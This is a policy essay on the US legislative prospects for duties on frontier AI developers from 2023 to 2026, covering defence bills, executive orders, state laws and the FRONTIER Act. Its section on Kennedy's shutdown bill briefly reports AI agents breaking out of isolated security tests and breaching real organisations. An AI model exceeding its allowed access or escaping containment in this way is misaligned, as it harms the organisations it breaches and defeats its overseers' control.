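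The drafter of an AI provision would have had some choice about which committee chair to ask. A duty built on the standards institute's testing work would have gone to the House Science Committee, which later approved the AI Safety Institute bill. General rules for companies would have gone to McMorris Rodgers at Energy and Commerce. An amendment to the Defense Production Act, which Biden later used for his reporting rule, would have involved Financial Services, then chaired by Patrick McHenry, a North Carolina Republican. But the drafter would have found it hard to keep a duty with penalties away from McMorris Rodgers, whatever the wording.

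The dates in this table come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA Funding Authorizations and Legislative Activity* (2024).

| Stage | Date in 2023 | Who could have stopped an AI duty |
|---|---|---|
| House committee markup | 13–21 June | The Armed Services chair, or another chair who refused a waiver |
| House floor amendments | Due 30 June or 7 July | The Rules Committee, by not allowing a vote |
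| Senate committee markup | 20–22 June | A majority of the Armed Services Committee |
| Senate floor | 19–27 July | One senator objecting to taking it up, or 41 voting against it |
| House–Senate negotiation | Until 6 December | The negotiators, other committee leaders, or party leaders |
| Final votes | 13–14 December | Only a chamber willing to reject the entire defence bill |

The House deadlines came early. The full Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 21 June, five weeks after Altman's testimony. A notice from the House Rules Committee (2023) set a deadline of 4 pm on 30 June for floor amendments. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Rules Cmte Meets on the FY2024 NDAA* (2023) reports 1,438 amendments by a deadline of 7 July, so the committee may have extended the time. According to the Congressional Record (2023), the committee allowed 289 of them to reach the floor under one rule and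 80 under another, about a quarter in total. An advocate who started drafting after the extinction statement of 30 May would have had about a month to write the text, find sponsors and get at least one waiver.

The Senate gave sponsors more time. Amendments that came to a vote needed 60 votes, and senators had voted on 24 and adopted 16 by the last day of debate, according to MeriTalk's *Schumer Senate Closing in on Passage of NDAA*. Leaders also added uncontroversial amendments in large batches, including one of 48 with 23 from each party and two bipartisan ones. The White House announced the companies' voluntary commitments on 21 July, two days after floor debate began, so a senator could have offered some of them as an amendment.

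Schumer and the three senators who later ran the forums with him added an AI package to the Senate's defense authorization bill, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI 'Group of Four' amendments package in Senate NDAA*. It consisted of studies, reports and rewards for finding flaws in the Defense Department's AI models. The closest it came to a duty on companies was a requirement that the department ensure, where appropriate, that its contracts allowed participation in the rewards programme. The package also required a report from financial regulators, which would also have covered what further powers they might need, according to CSET's *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker*.

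*FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023) lists AI provisions in both chambers' bills, which instruct or fund government bodies. Schumer controlled the floor and had two Republican partners, yet his group used the defence bill to gather information. Supporters never tested whether 60 senators would have voted for a short reporting duty that July, and the record contains few other untested opportunities.

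### The negotiation and a near-identical failure

After both chambers passed their versions of the bill, the chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services committees led the negotiation. Congressional staff call them the "big four". In 2023 they were the Republicans Mike Rogers and Roger Wicker and the Democrats Jack Reed and Adam Smith. They can settle most military questions themselves, but consult other committees on provisions outside their subject and send the hardest disputes to party leaders. They filed the final text on 6 December, after which members could only accept or reject the whole bill.

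That autumn, the negotiators had to decide on a provision much like the imagined AI duty. Senators Bob Casey, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, wanted American companies to tell the government when they invested in semiconductors, AI and other advanced technology in China and a few other countries. Their original bill would have let the government review such investments, but their weaker amendment required only notification, according to Clifford Chance's *Senate Passed Amendment to the 2024 NDAA to Increase Oversight* (2023). The Senate voted 91 to 6 for the amendment, which would have given investors two weeks to report to the Treasury, according to Washington Examiner's *Senate mostly unified on China provisions despite NDAA fights*.

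The House bill had no such provision, as the American Action Forum's *NDAA Capital Investment Amendments* (2023) noted, so the provision's survival depended on the negotiation. McHenry opposed it because he preferred sanctions on individual Chinese companies to rules for whole industries. Two other Republican chairs, Michael McCaul of Foreign Affairs and Mike Gallagher of the select committee on China, supported notification. Speaker Johnson dropped it anyway and told the chairs to settle their differences early in 2024, according to Bloomberg News' *House Speaker Johnson Drops China Investment Curbs From Defense Bill* (2023). Andy Barr, a senior Republican on McHenry's committee, expected the negotiators to drop everything else in its jurisdiction too, including cryptocurrency bills that McHenry wanted. McHenry therefore succeeded in blocking notification, though he may have given up something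 to do it.

The investment amendment is the best available evidence about an AI reporting duty because the two are alike in almost every important way. Both put a modest paperwork duty on American technology companies for a national-security purpose. The amendment also had 91 votes in the Senate, the support of two House chairs and an executive order from Biden on the same subject. An AI duty would probably have had fewer advantages, and a single determined chair could still have stopped it.

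Johnson did have some power, however. The National Interest's *Mistake*, a commentary by two advisers at the conservative Heritage Foundation, complains that he could have overruled McHenry. In the same negotiation, House leaders did accept a fight to keep the Section 702 surveillance power from expiring. In the terms of the feasibility debate, notification was achievable for Johnson but not for the 91 senators, because his unwillingness was a constraint they faced. Congress eventually put restrictions on such investments into the defence bill enacted in December 2025, after McHenry had left.

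Congress had one later chance in 2023. Negotiators can add text that neither chamber has passed, as they did with Section 702, and they had 37 days to copy a reporting duty from Biden's AI order of 30 October. But Johnson had been Speaker for only five days when Biden signed the order, and he would have had to help turn a Democratic president's AI policy into law just after Republicans had removed the previous Speaker for working with Democrats.

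A rough calculation shows where effort would have counted. Suppose finished text existed by June. Give it a 60% chance in the Senate, a 30% chance that every House chair with a claim to the subject would consent, and a 60% chance that the negotiators and party leaders would then keep it:

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108, or about 11%

These figures are guesses. If Senate passage were certain, the estimated chance of a statute would rise only to 18%, whereas if the House chairs were certain to consent, it would rise to 36%. Advocates who wanted this law should have spent June 2023 with the staff of a few House Republican chairs, but most of the access they described was to other people.

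The next year's defence bill gave sponsors more time to prepare, but the political conditions were worse. Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) reported that by September 2024 the bill was one of the only vehicles left for technology legislation. Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) reported that Reed and Wicker filed a package of 93 amendments that month with the support of both parties, the relevant committees and Senate leaders. An AI duty would have needed the same support, which meant satisfying Cruz. Schumer's own AI contribution was a centre for AI-enabled weapons. Scalise had by then told House Republicans what they should not support, and after the November election his party could wait until January.

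More recent defence bills follow the same pattern. The version the House passed in July 2026 includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, but the programme covers only the Defense Department's own systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators also tried that year to use the bill to exempt AI from antitrust law.

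### Trading state laws for federal duties

To win over House Republicans and companies that wanted a single national standard, sponsors could have offered to preempt state AI laws. Developers would have accepted federal testing and reporting requirements in return for relief from state ones. The nearest precedent is the 2022 privacy bill, which offered a similar exchange. It passed a House committee, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi did not bring it to a floor vote.

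Trading federal duties for relief from state ones would have been difficult in 2023 because the states had not yet done much that frontier developers wanted to escape. State legislators introduced over 440% more AI bills in 2023 than in 2022, by Turner Lee and Malamud's figures, but few dealt with the most capable models. A company's lawyer could reasonably have advised against accepting definite federal duties to avoid state duties that might never come.

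An offer to preempt state law became more valuable to companies in February 2024, when a California senator introduced SB 1047, and less valuable in September, when the governor vetoed it. For about seven months, a federal sponsor could have offered companies relief from a specific state bill. But no federal bill imposing duties on frontier developers was far enough along to take advantage of this, and Californians in Congress would have had a new reason to object to preemption.

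Advocates in 2023 had much less to offer in an exchange of this kind than they would have had by 2025, when states were passing AI laws in large numbers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) repeats the trade group's count of 131 enacted that year. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed such an exchange in 2026, beginning with a draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes.

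### Liability instead of an agency

A law letting people sue AI developers for harm, perhaps under strict liability, needs no regulator, so it would have answered McCarthy's objection to a new agency. A bill creating a new right to sue would also normally go to the Judiciary Committee, as the DEFIANCE Act did. Durbin chaired that committee and Graham was its senior Republican, and their DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate without an objection. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Commerce Committee, where Cruz was the senior Republican, because Section 230 is part of communications law.

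FOSTA is the precedent for a liability strategy, since it opened websites to lawsuits that Section 230 had blocked. But FOSTA and the DEFIANCE Act each dealt with one kind of sexual harm. A general law on AI liability would have covered harms that nobody could list in advance, the same problem that made the Kids Online Safety Act hard to pass. Opponents could also easily reply that people can already sue under state law for injuries caused by defective products, so Congress should let the courts work out how that law applies to AI.

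House Republicans would still have rejected a bill that replaced the agency with lawsuits, because they opposed both. Scalise's meeting in June 2024 ruled out bills that "unleashed" trial lawyers on developers. Sponsors could not easily have hidden a liability rule in the defence bill either. In 2020, when Trump demanded that the defence bill repeal Section 230, a memo from Rep. Norcross's office dismissed the proposal as "unrelated to national defense". Negotiators would probably have said the same about strict liability for chatbots.

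### A case built on China and weapons

Arguing for a law on national security grounds gives Republicans a reason to support federal power over companies, and it brings in the committees on defence, intelligence and foreign affairs. Supporters of the TikTok law used this strategy. Romney's group also used it for its 2024 licensing framework, but the group's bill came too late for committee action.

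Congress has also used the security argument to regulate American companies. Its 2024 ban on selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries binds American data brokers. The investment amendment would have bound American companies too, but it failed. The chair of the main House committee wrote the data ban, and the chair of another committee helped defeat the investment amendment. The opinion of one powerful member seems to have mattered more than the security argument.

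Appealing to national security also helps opponents. Barr agreed that investment in China was a national-security problem, but said Congress must not do anything that would "unduly impair US competitiveness". An AI developer could make the same argument more forcefully, since a rule that delayed American training runs would not delay Chinese ones. The strategy therefore suits a duty to protect models from theft or report dangerous test results, which would hardly slow developers down, much better than it suits a licensing law.

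### Campaign money and organised voters

The other strategies offer legislators a more acceptable bill, whereas campaign money and organised voters can change what legislators want. In 2023 the typical House Republican had little reason to want any AI law.

The lobbying figures are less lopsided than people often assume. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent about $260,000 in 2023 and its competitor Anthropic spent about $280,000. A single wealthy donor to AI safety could have matched both. Meta, however, spent about $19 million, and more than 450 organisations reported lobbying on AI, up from 158 in 2022. Most of them also lobbied on other subjects, so their totals overstate the money spent on AI. The disclosures would not include the unpaid work of the Center for AI Policy's first volunteers.

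Cryptocurrency companies are the obvious model for a better-funded campaign, but their example is hard to apply to 2023 because the GENIUS Act came from the next Congress. Their money may have had some effect before the 2024 election. The House passed an earlier cryptocurrency bill in May 2024 with 71 Democratic votes, after the industry had begun spending in that year's primaries, but the Senate never took it up. If AI safety donors had started in mid-2023, they might likewise have won over some members by the spring of 2024 and still run out of time to pass a statute.

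Organised voters would have been harder to find. The most effective campaigners for technology laws have been victims and their families, and in 2023 the public knew of nobody who had lost a child to a frontier model. The closest to an organised group were the actors' and writers' unions, which were on strike that summer partly over AI. They were concerned about jobs and the use of their likenesses, and opponents of SB 1047 later used the actors' support for the bill as an argument against it.

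### What Biden obtained without Congress

On 30 October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to use an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, on AI developers. The act gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. One section lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base, with a fine or up to a year in prison for those who wilfully refuse.

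The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security. Until the Commerce Department set a better definition, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies had to tell the government about:

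- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it
- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous

Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take almost twelve days to reach the main threshold for a model.

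Turner Lee and Malamud wrote in January 2024 that the standards in Biden's AI policies were enforceable only on federal agencies. That was true of most of Biden's executive order, but its reporting duty bound private companies. This duty was close to the one imagined above for the defence bill, and Biden imposed it without a vote. However, it did not let the government stop a company from releasing a model, even if the company had reported that the model seemed dangerous.

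The reporting duty in Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Turner Lee and Malamud had warned a year earlier that Biden's policies might prove "toothless and transitory" without legislation.

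The sequence of bills does not suggest that Biden's executive order took the place of a statute by giving legislators an excuse to leave AI to the White House. Thune and Klobuchar introduced their bill sixteen days after the order, and Romney's group published its framework the following April. No sponsor is known to have abandoned a reporting bill because the order made it unnecessary. Biden also had little reason to wait for Congress, since the House had no Speaker for most of the month in which he signed the order. But the legislation he asked Congress to pass in the order was a data privacy law, and he might also have pressed for a permanent version of the reporting duty.

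Some people who had lobbied for AI legislation later argued that working through one party's administration had made a fairly neutral subject partisan, for the sake of a rule that would reduce the danger only slightly. They would have insisted on Republican sponsors before asking for anything.

The fate of the AI Safety Institute bill supports the argument that Biden's executive order hurt AI legislation, since the institute's connection with the order helped to stop the bill from passing. But McCarthy had opposed a new agency the month before Biden signed the order, and many House Republicans already disliked regulation. Hawley, Romney and Moran all supported some form of licensing, two of them after the order. People who met Republican staff in 2025 found that many were open to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting for Trump to take a position. The order probably did real damage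 to measures that looked like extensions of it and less to other measures.

The order was a reasonable choice for Biden because it got him reports, which Congress was unlikely to require that year. It was riskier for the advocates who encouraged it, because they also needed Republican votes for later legislation. Leicht's alternative, building up a government testing institute, carried the same risk.

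### How likely each size of statute was

These estimates are inferences from the cases above. Each is for a scenario in which capable advocates and sponsors began in the spring of 2023 and used the best available combination of strategies.

A licensing law would have had perhaps a one or two percent chance of passing. A security argument might have attracted more Republican senators like Romney, but House leaders opposed both licences and a new agency, and none of the six strategies gave them a strong reason to change their minds. Companies did not value preemption enough in 2023 to accept licensing in exchange, and campaign money would probably have taken effect too late. Replacing the licence with liability or reporting requirements would have made it a different law.

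Congress had about a one in ten chance of enacting duties for frontier AI. Nearly all of that chance lay in adding a short reporting duty to the defence bill signed in December 2023, with a security purpose and the consent of the relevant House chairs. This would have required legislative text within weeks of Altman's testimony, when the advocates had none. A broader duty to prevent severe harm would have been much less likely to pass, as would any version that sponsors first proposed in 2024.

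**A single-issue statute banning sexual deepfakes would have had roughly even odds of passing.** House leaders accepted the Take It Down Act as part of the December 2024 spending agreement, which failed for other reasons. If sponsors had introduced the same bill in autumn 2023, when the New Jersey case became known, they would have had time to try the 2024 defence bill or a separate House vote before relying on a last-minute spending package. The odds are no better than even because the House had the DEFIANCE Act for five months and never voted on it. A ban on deceptive election videos would have been less likely to pass, since it raised harder questions about free speech and many House Republicans preferred to wait until after the election.

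## Whether stronger public alarm moves Congress, judged by 2023 and 2026

The odds just given assume the public mood of 2023. If Congress didn't pass a law that year because public pressure was too weak, stronger pressure should have made one more likely later. Public pressure was much stronger by the autumn of 2026, but Congress still had not imposed general duties on the developers of frontier models.

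### Support for rules, and how much voters cared

Most Americans already wanted the government to regulate AI in 2023. That April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 adults whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. About 70% said yes and 21% said no. This appears to support a licensing statute, since a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. In July, YouGov polled about 1,000 voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and found that 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up.

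The Pew Research Center, which takes no side on regulation, surveyed 11,201 adults in summer 2023. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 38% in December 2022, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT, 67% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots, and 31% worried more that it would go too far.

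None of these questions mentioned any drawbacks. A respondent could favour an FDA for AI without considering product delays, a larger bureaucracy or competition with China, arguments a senator would hear before voting. The comparison with the FDA may also have raised support by linking the idea to a familiar agency.

A legislator deciding what to work on also needs to know whether the issue will affect how people vote, and the 2023 polls suggested that AI would affect few votes. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In 2023 they usually named the government, inflation or immigration, and hardly anyone named AI. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 72% said they worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all. A House Republican who ignored the large majority favoring regulation was therefore unlikely to lose many votes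 over it.

In 2026, support for rules was about as high as in 2023. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The question's wording differs too much from Pew's for a precise comparison, but nothing suggests a surge in support. Pew repeated its question about concern and excitement in 2025, and 50% were mainly concerned.

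The clearer change was in how much the subject mattered at elections. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in the NBC News exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Other reports of the same poll describe the subject as "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not their most important issue. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher in Nazzaro and Frazin's account.

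These figures exaggerate the change since 2023, because a voter who would never mention AI unprompted can still call it a major factor when a pollster asks about it. They also reflect concern about data centres more than concern about dangerous models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by a team of survey researchers, reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked for reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI or its industry.

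Opposition to data centres may still be partly about AI itself. CBS News found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. But a legislator could satisfy these voters with a bill about electricity. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, direct federal energy regulators to protect customers from costs that data centres create, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

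### Kennedy's shutdown bill

The people most worried about AI itself also had better evidence in 2026 than in 2023, when most warnings were about things no AI system had yet done. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests.

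*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down, and that Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Rahm Emanuel, once Barack Obama's chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never known an industry or a chief executive to ask for regulation. In fact, Altman had asked for licensing in May 2023, but that request came from one executive. By 2026 the appeals were more numerous and followed real break-ins.

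The Associated Press asked members of Congress that week, and those in both parties expected nothing to happen. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed the unfinished work on elections and the budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Hammond had said much the same about shocks in 2023. If Warner was right, the break-ins were not a big enough shock, since they hurt only a few companies and killed nobody.

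On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a way to shut it down. Companies would have controlled the switch, so the bill did not need to give a regulator the power to use it. Kennedy was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and about models that people could no longer control.

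Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, as Anews reported. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. Paul's argument for understanding the technology first was similar to Schumer's reason for holding his forums in 2023, so it was still in use after three years of hearings, forums and reports.

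Paul's question about doctors was about scope. A threshold based on training computation, like the one in Biden's order, would exclude nearly all medical software. But a senator can object to a request for unanimous consent without negotiating over the wording, and the objection ended the request.

Hawley's request in December 2023 had also met an objection, which again left the bill's support in the Senate untested. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. He thought his own proposal was the only one the Senate could manage soon.

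### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt of 2026 came from the House. On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It included a new version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, the AI Safety Institute bill that Cruz had fought in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft covered so much, from cybersecurity to teacher training, that as a single bill it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it up and introduced its safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

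The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
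| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to records and assessments |

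Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model poses a catastrophic risk if it could contribute materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The bill excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

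Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

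This is a frontier-duties statute, since a developer could train and release a model without asking permission, although outside verifiers would need licences. Its emergency power still goes well beyond the reporting rule in Biden's order.

Obernolte's name on such a bill is the best evidence that some Republicans had changed their position. In June 2024 he had cited Scalise's opposition to universal licensing and new federal agencies. Two years later he was proposing a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, mandatory audits and an emergency brake. He had not entirely abandoned his party's position, because the bill placed the new official inside an existing department instead of creating an agency, and it also offered companies something in return.

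The June draft would have preempted state law by stopping states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. The July bill was narrower, barring states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

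Because of preemption, the sponsors lost support among people who wanted regulation. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the June draft's preemption provision a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Ted Lieu and the other chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks, although Lieu had led the 2024 task force with Obernolte. ARI responded to the July bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Some in the industry objected to the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

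The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the Science Committee had approved eleven other bills based on the June draft, but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan published an outline that would turn the ceiling into a floor, letting states keep laws that protected people more than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. At the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cited a report that Trahan might go ahead without him. A floor would satisfy many critics in her party but remove most of what companies stood to gain from the bargain.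 The same choice between a floor and a ceiling had split supporters of the 2022 privacy bill.

### States that passed the laws Congress did not

California, New York and Illinois have regulated frontier developers while Congress has not. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut a model down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it targeted models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He asked a group of experts for advice and, exactly a year later, signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

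The sequence counts somewhat against Leicht's fear that an early failure makes later laws harder to pass. SB 1047 failed, but its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, got a binding law through a year later. The second law required much less of companies, as Leicht could point out, but it still imposed duties on frontier AI developers. Wiener will now bring the subject to the US House, where he won a seat that November.

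New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. Trahan's office lists the RAISE Act, California's law and Illinois's SB 315 as the closely related state laws that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause was aimed at.

AI developers had lobbied in these states too, so their opposition to rules cannot fully explain why Congress did nothing. Passing a law is easier in a state legislature, where a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature are normally enough. Neither California's senate nor New York's has an equivalent of the 60-vote filibuster. But Democrats also controlled both chambers and the governorship in all three states, so the comparison can't separate the effect of simpler procedure from the effect of full control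 by a party more favourable to regulation.

Republican-controlled Utah offers a small test. In 2026, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things affect a primary, so the result is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests the White House was more hostile to such a law than Republican voters in that district.

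### Attempts to stop the states

Congress has also refused to block state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in their main budget bill, which could not be filibustered and so needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The House passed the bill with the moratorium. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version, but Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

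That margin overstates the opposition. Cruz had championed the moratorium and still voted to remove it, presumably because it was going to lose anyway. Voting to let states regulate also didn't commit anyone to a federal rule. But the bill needed only a simple majority and Republicans had 53 seats, so the vote does show that at least a few of them cared enough to defeat something their leaders and much of the industry wanted.

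In November 2025, Trump and Scalise tried again with the annual defence bill, as Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported. That attempt failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for any state whose AI rules were "onerous", as Broadband Breakfast reported.

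An executive order can threaten a state law but not repeal it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month. According to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Colorado's governor was more cautious and signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI law in May 2026, after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Congress had not enacted one by December.

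The president and the House majority leader both wanted the defence bill, which had to pass, to preempt state AI laws, but they could not get this included. Their failure is evidence that the industry does not always get what it wants from Congress. Congress has found it hard to regulate AI or to stop states from regulating it.

### Chips in the 2026 defence bill

The likeliest AI-related law of 2026 concerns the chips used to train and run models. In early December, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that congressional leaders and the relevant chairs had agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill:

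- **The AI Overwatch Act** would stop companies from selling advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require advanced chips sent abroad to have some means of tracking their location or monitoring stock.
- **The Match Act** would further restrict sales of the machines that make chips.

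These would be enforceable duties on private companies, so the package would count as binding law on a single issue. When Eastland wrote, negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. The House had passed its version of the defence bill by only 219 to 206 in July, and the same month Senate Democrats blocked the Senate from starting debate on its own, partly over Trump's military action against Iran, according to MeriTalk.

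A year earlier, negotiators had removed a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Its sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, said the company had spent $5 million fighting it. This time, Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both supported adding chip restrictions. Tim Scott of the Senate Banking Committee was the last chair to agree, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

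This is close to the sudden burst of lawmaking that Hammond described. The bills already existed, the defence bill was available to carry them, and the scandal weakened the company most able to stop them. It also fits the record of other technology laws, since the measures are narrow and aimed at a foreign adversary. The shock had almost nothing to do with models escaping human control. AI agents had broken into American organisations in July, but the break-ins did not lead congressional leaders to add any duty on model developers to the defence bill.

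### Two explanations for inaction in 2026

One explanation for the missing law is that Congress's structure was the main obstacle in both years. The other is that opposition had grown by 2026, which would mean that supporters of a law had an easier task in 2023. The two years differ in several ways at once:

| | 2023 | 2026, before the new Congress |
|---|---|---|
| House | Narrow Republican majority | Narrow Republican majority |
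| Senate | Democratic, 51–49 | Republican, 53–47 |
| President | Biden, who secured voluntary promises and required reports | Trump, who opposed state rules and wanted a light national standard |
| Public support for regulation | About two-thirds | About two-thirds |
| AI as a voting issue | Very low | Substantial, mostly through data centres |
| Evidence of dangerous AI behaviour | Mostly predictions | Break-ins at real organisations |
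| State frontier laws | None | Three |

Two things moved in opposite directions:

change in the chance of a law = effect of more alarm − effect of stronger opposition

Congress passed no statute imposing duties on frontier AI developers in either 2023 or 2026, so little appears to have changed. The outcomes would look just as similar if neither public alarm nor opposition had any effect, or if both had large effects that roughly cancelled out. Comparing the outcomes therefore cannot settle the dispute, and the evidence has to come mostly from the details of what blocked each bill.

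There is good evidence that opposition had become stronger. Trump's White House intervened against a bill in a single state legislature, which Biden's had no reason to do. In August 2025, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Advocates also had more to lose from an offer of federal duties in exchange for preemption. In 2023 they would have given up little, but by 2026 the offer threatened three state laws they had fought for, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it.

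This does not show that a law was within reach in 2023. In the earlier worked example, the person least willing to accept AI rules sets the limit. In 2023 that person was probably the typical House Republican or a House leader, and McCarthy already opposed a new agency. Biden's friendlier position would have mattered only after House Republicans had agreed to something, most plausibly a short reporting duty in the defence bill. The stronger argument for 2023 is that many House Republicans had not yet taken a public position. Scalise did not give his members a list of unacceptable AI bills until June 2024, so an early sponsor might have reached some of them before then.

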